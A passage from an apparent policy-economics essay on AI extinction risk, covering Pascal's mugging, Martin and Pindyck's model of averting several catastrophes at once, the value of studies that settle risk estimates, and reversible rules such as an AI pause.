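The loss from AI is also finite if only living people count, because a catastrophe can kill at most about 8 billion people. Weitzman's warning about the cap still applies, because the answer depends heavily on whether foreigners and future generations count. Nordhaus's point about governments responding in time is reassuring if harm from AI grows gradually, but much less so if people suddenly lose control of AI.

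The philosopher Bostrom illustrates this problem with a story he calls Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises to repay him many times over tomorrow. The man thinks this very unlikely, so the mugger promises more. However small the man thinks the chance is, some promise is large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

The superforecasters' estimate of AI risk, the lowest of those discussed, is close to an American's yearly chance of being murdered, which people readily pay police to reduce. Critics are therefore unfair to these estimates when they say that concern about AI also depends on tiny probabilities. The criticism applies better to small projects. Counting only American lives, a $1 million grant would break even by lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 billion, and nobody could ever check whether it had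 done so (extension). Donors can partly avoid this problem by judging a whole program of research, whose effect might be large enough to measure.

Ignoring all very small probabilities is a poor solution. If factory owners could ignore any risk below 1 in a million, the owner of a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding could ignore that risk by assessing the plant as 2,000 separate parts, each with a risk of 1 in 2 million.

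### Several catastrophes at once

The cost-benefit test usually evaluates one threat at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that this can give the wrong answer when a society faces several large threats. Paying to avert one threat leaves less money, which makes paying to avert the next a greater sacrifice, so measures that each pass the test alone may not all be worth taking.

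An invented example uses their method with a risk aversion of 2. A society faces five independent catastrophes. It would give up 20 percent of its consumption forever to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 15 percent, so every measure passes by itself. Averting one is worth a 25 percent rise in consumption, since 80 percent of 125 is 100. In Martin and Pindyck's model, these benefits add up, but the costs multiply:

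result = 100 × 0.85<sup>n</sup> × (1 + 0.25 × n)

Here n is the number of catastrophes averted, and 100 is how well off people are with no protection.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption left after paying | Result, counting the protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 85% | 106 |
| 2 | 72% | 108 |
| 3 | 61% | 107 |
| 4 | 52% | 104 |
| 5 | 44% | 99.8 |

The society should avert two catastrophes and live with the other three. Averting all five would leave it slightly worse off than averting none.

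The effect matters only when protection takes a large share of income. The extra $75 billion for homeland security was about 0.25 percent of today's American GDP, and donors and the British institute together spend less than 0.01 percent on AI safety. At those levels, paying for one kind of protection barely affects what a country can afford to spend on others. The effect would be large at Jones's 15.8 percent of GDP. A government that spent that much on AI safety would have to ask what it could still afford to spend on pandemics and nuclear war, even if each program looked worthwhile by itself.

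### Paying to find out more

Information can be worth buying even when people disagree widely about the probability. Suppose a government is considering a program that costs $75 billion a year and would remove 5 percent of the extinction risk from AI. It does not know whether that risk is 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 20,500. The program's benefits, counting only American lives, would be $170 billion a year at the higher risk and $8 billion at the lower one. The table shows the value of learning which figure is right (extension).

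| Confidence in the higher figure | Best decision without a study | Value of settling the question |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Do not start the program | $9.5 billion a year |
| 50% | Start it | $33 billion a year |
| 90% | Start it | $6.7 billion a year |

In the top row, the study has a 10 percent chance of showing that the government should start a program with a net benefit of $95 billion. In the bottom row, it has a 10 percent chance of preventing a net loss of $67 billion.

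No single study will settle the probability of extinction, but a $100 million study would be worth its cost in all three rows if it had even a 1.5 percent chance of doing so. The same reasoning supports disclosure laws, trials with current models and careful records of near misses.

The argument fails if the answer would not change what anyone does. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who wrote of terrorism that "the political incentives here work only one way." A politician who supports more security can never be proved wrong, because a quiet year can be taken as evidence that the measures worked and an attack as evidence that more are needed. Such a politician has no use for a study. Similarly, tests serve no purpose, except perhaps publicity, if an AI company would release its model whatever the results.

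Complex analysis can also produce little information. In 2012 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, evaluated a risk tool built for the Department of Homeland Security. The tool had thousands of inputs, many of which nobody could estimate precisely, and RAND warned that the tool's results could be "completely wrong." It also ran so slowly that analysts could not check how much the results depended on its assumptions. A simple break-even calculation that a reader can check by hand may be more useful.

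A government can also pay to keep its options open. Working out how to verify an international halt to AI training would cost far less than the halt itself and would let governments decide later whether they want one. Without that work, they might find strong evidence of danger and have no way to act on it together.

Because extinction is permanent, this reasoning favors measures that officials can reverse, such as a pause. But some safety rules are hard to remove. In 2013, officials tried and failed to let American airline passengers carry more kinds of small knives, even though the public had accepted it when airports dropped several other security measures after 9/11, such as asking passengers whether they had packed their own bags. An AI rule that expires after two or three years unless lawmakers renew it would make them look at the evidence again.
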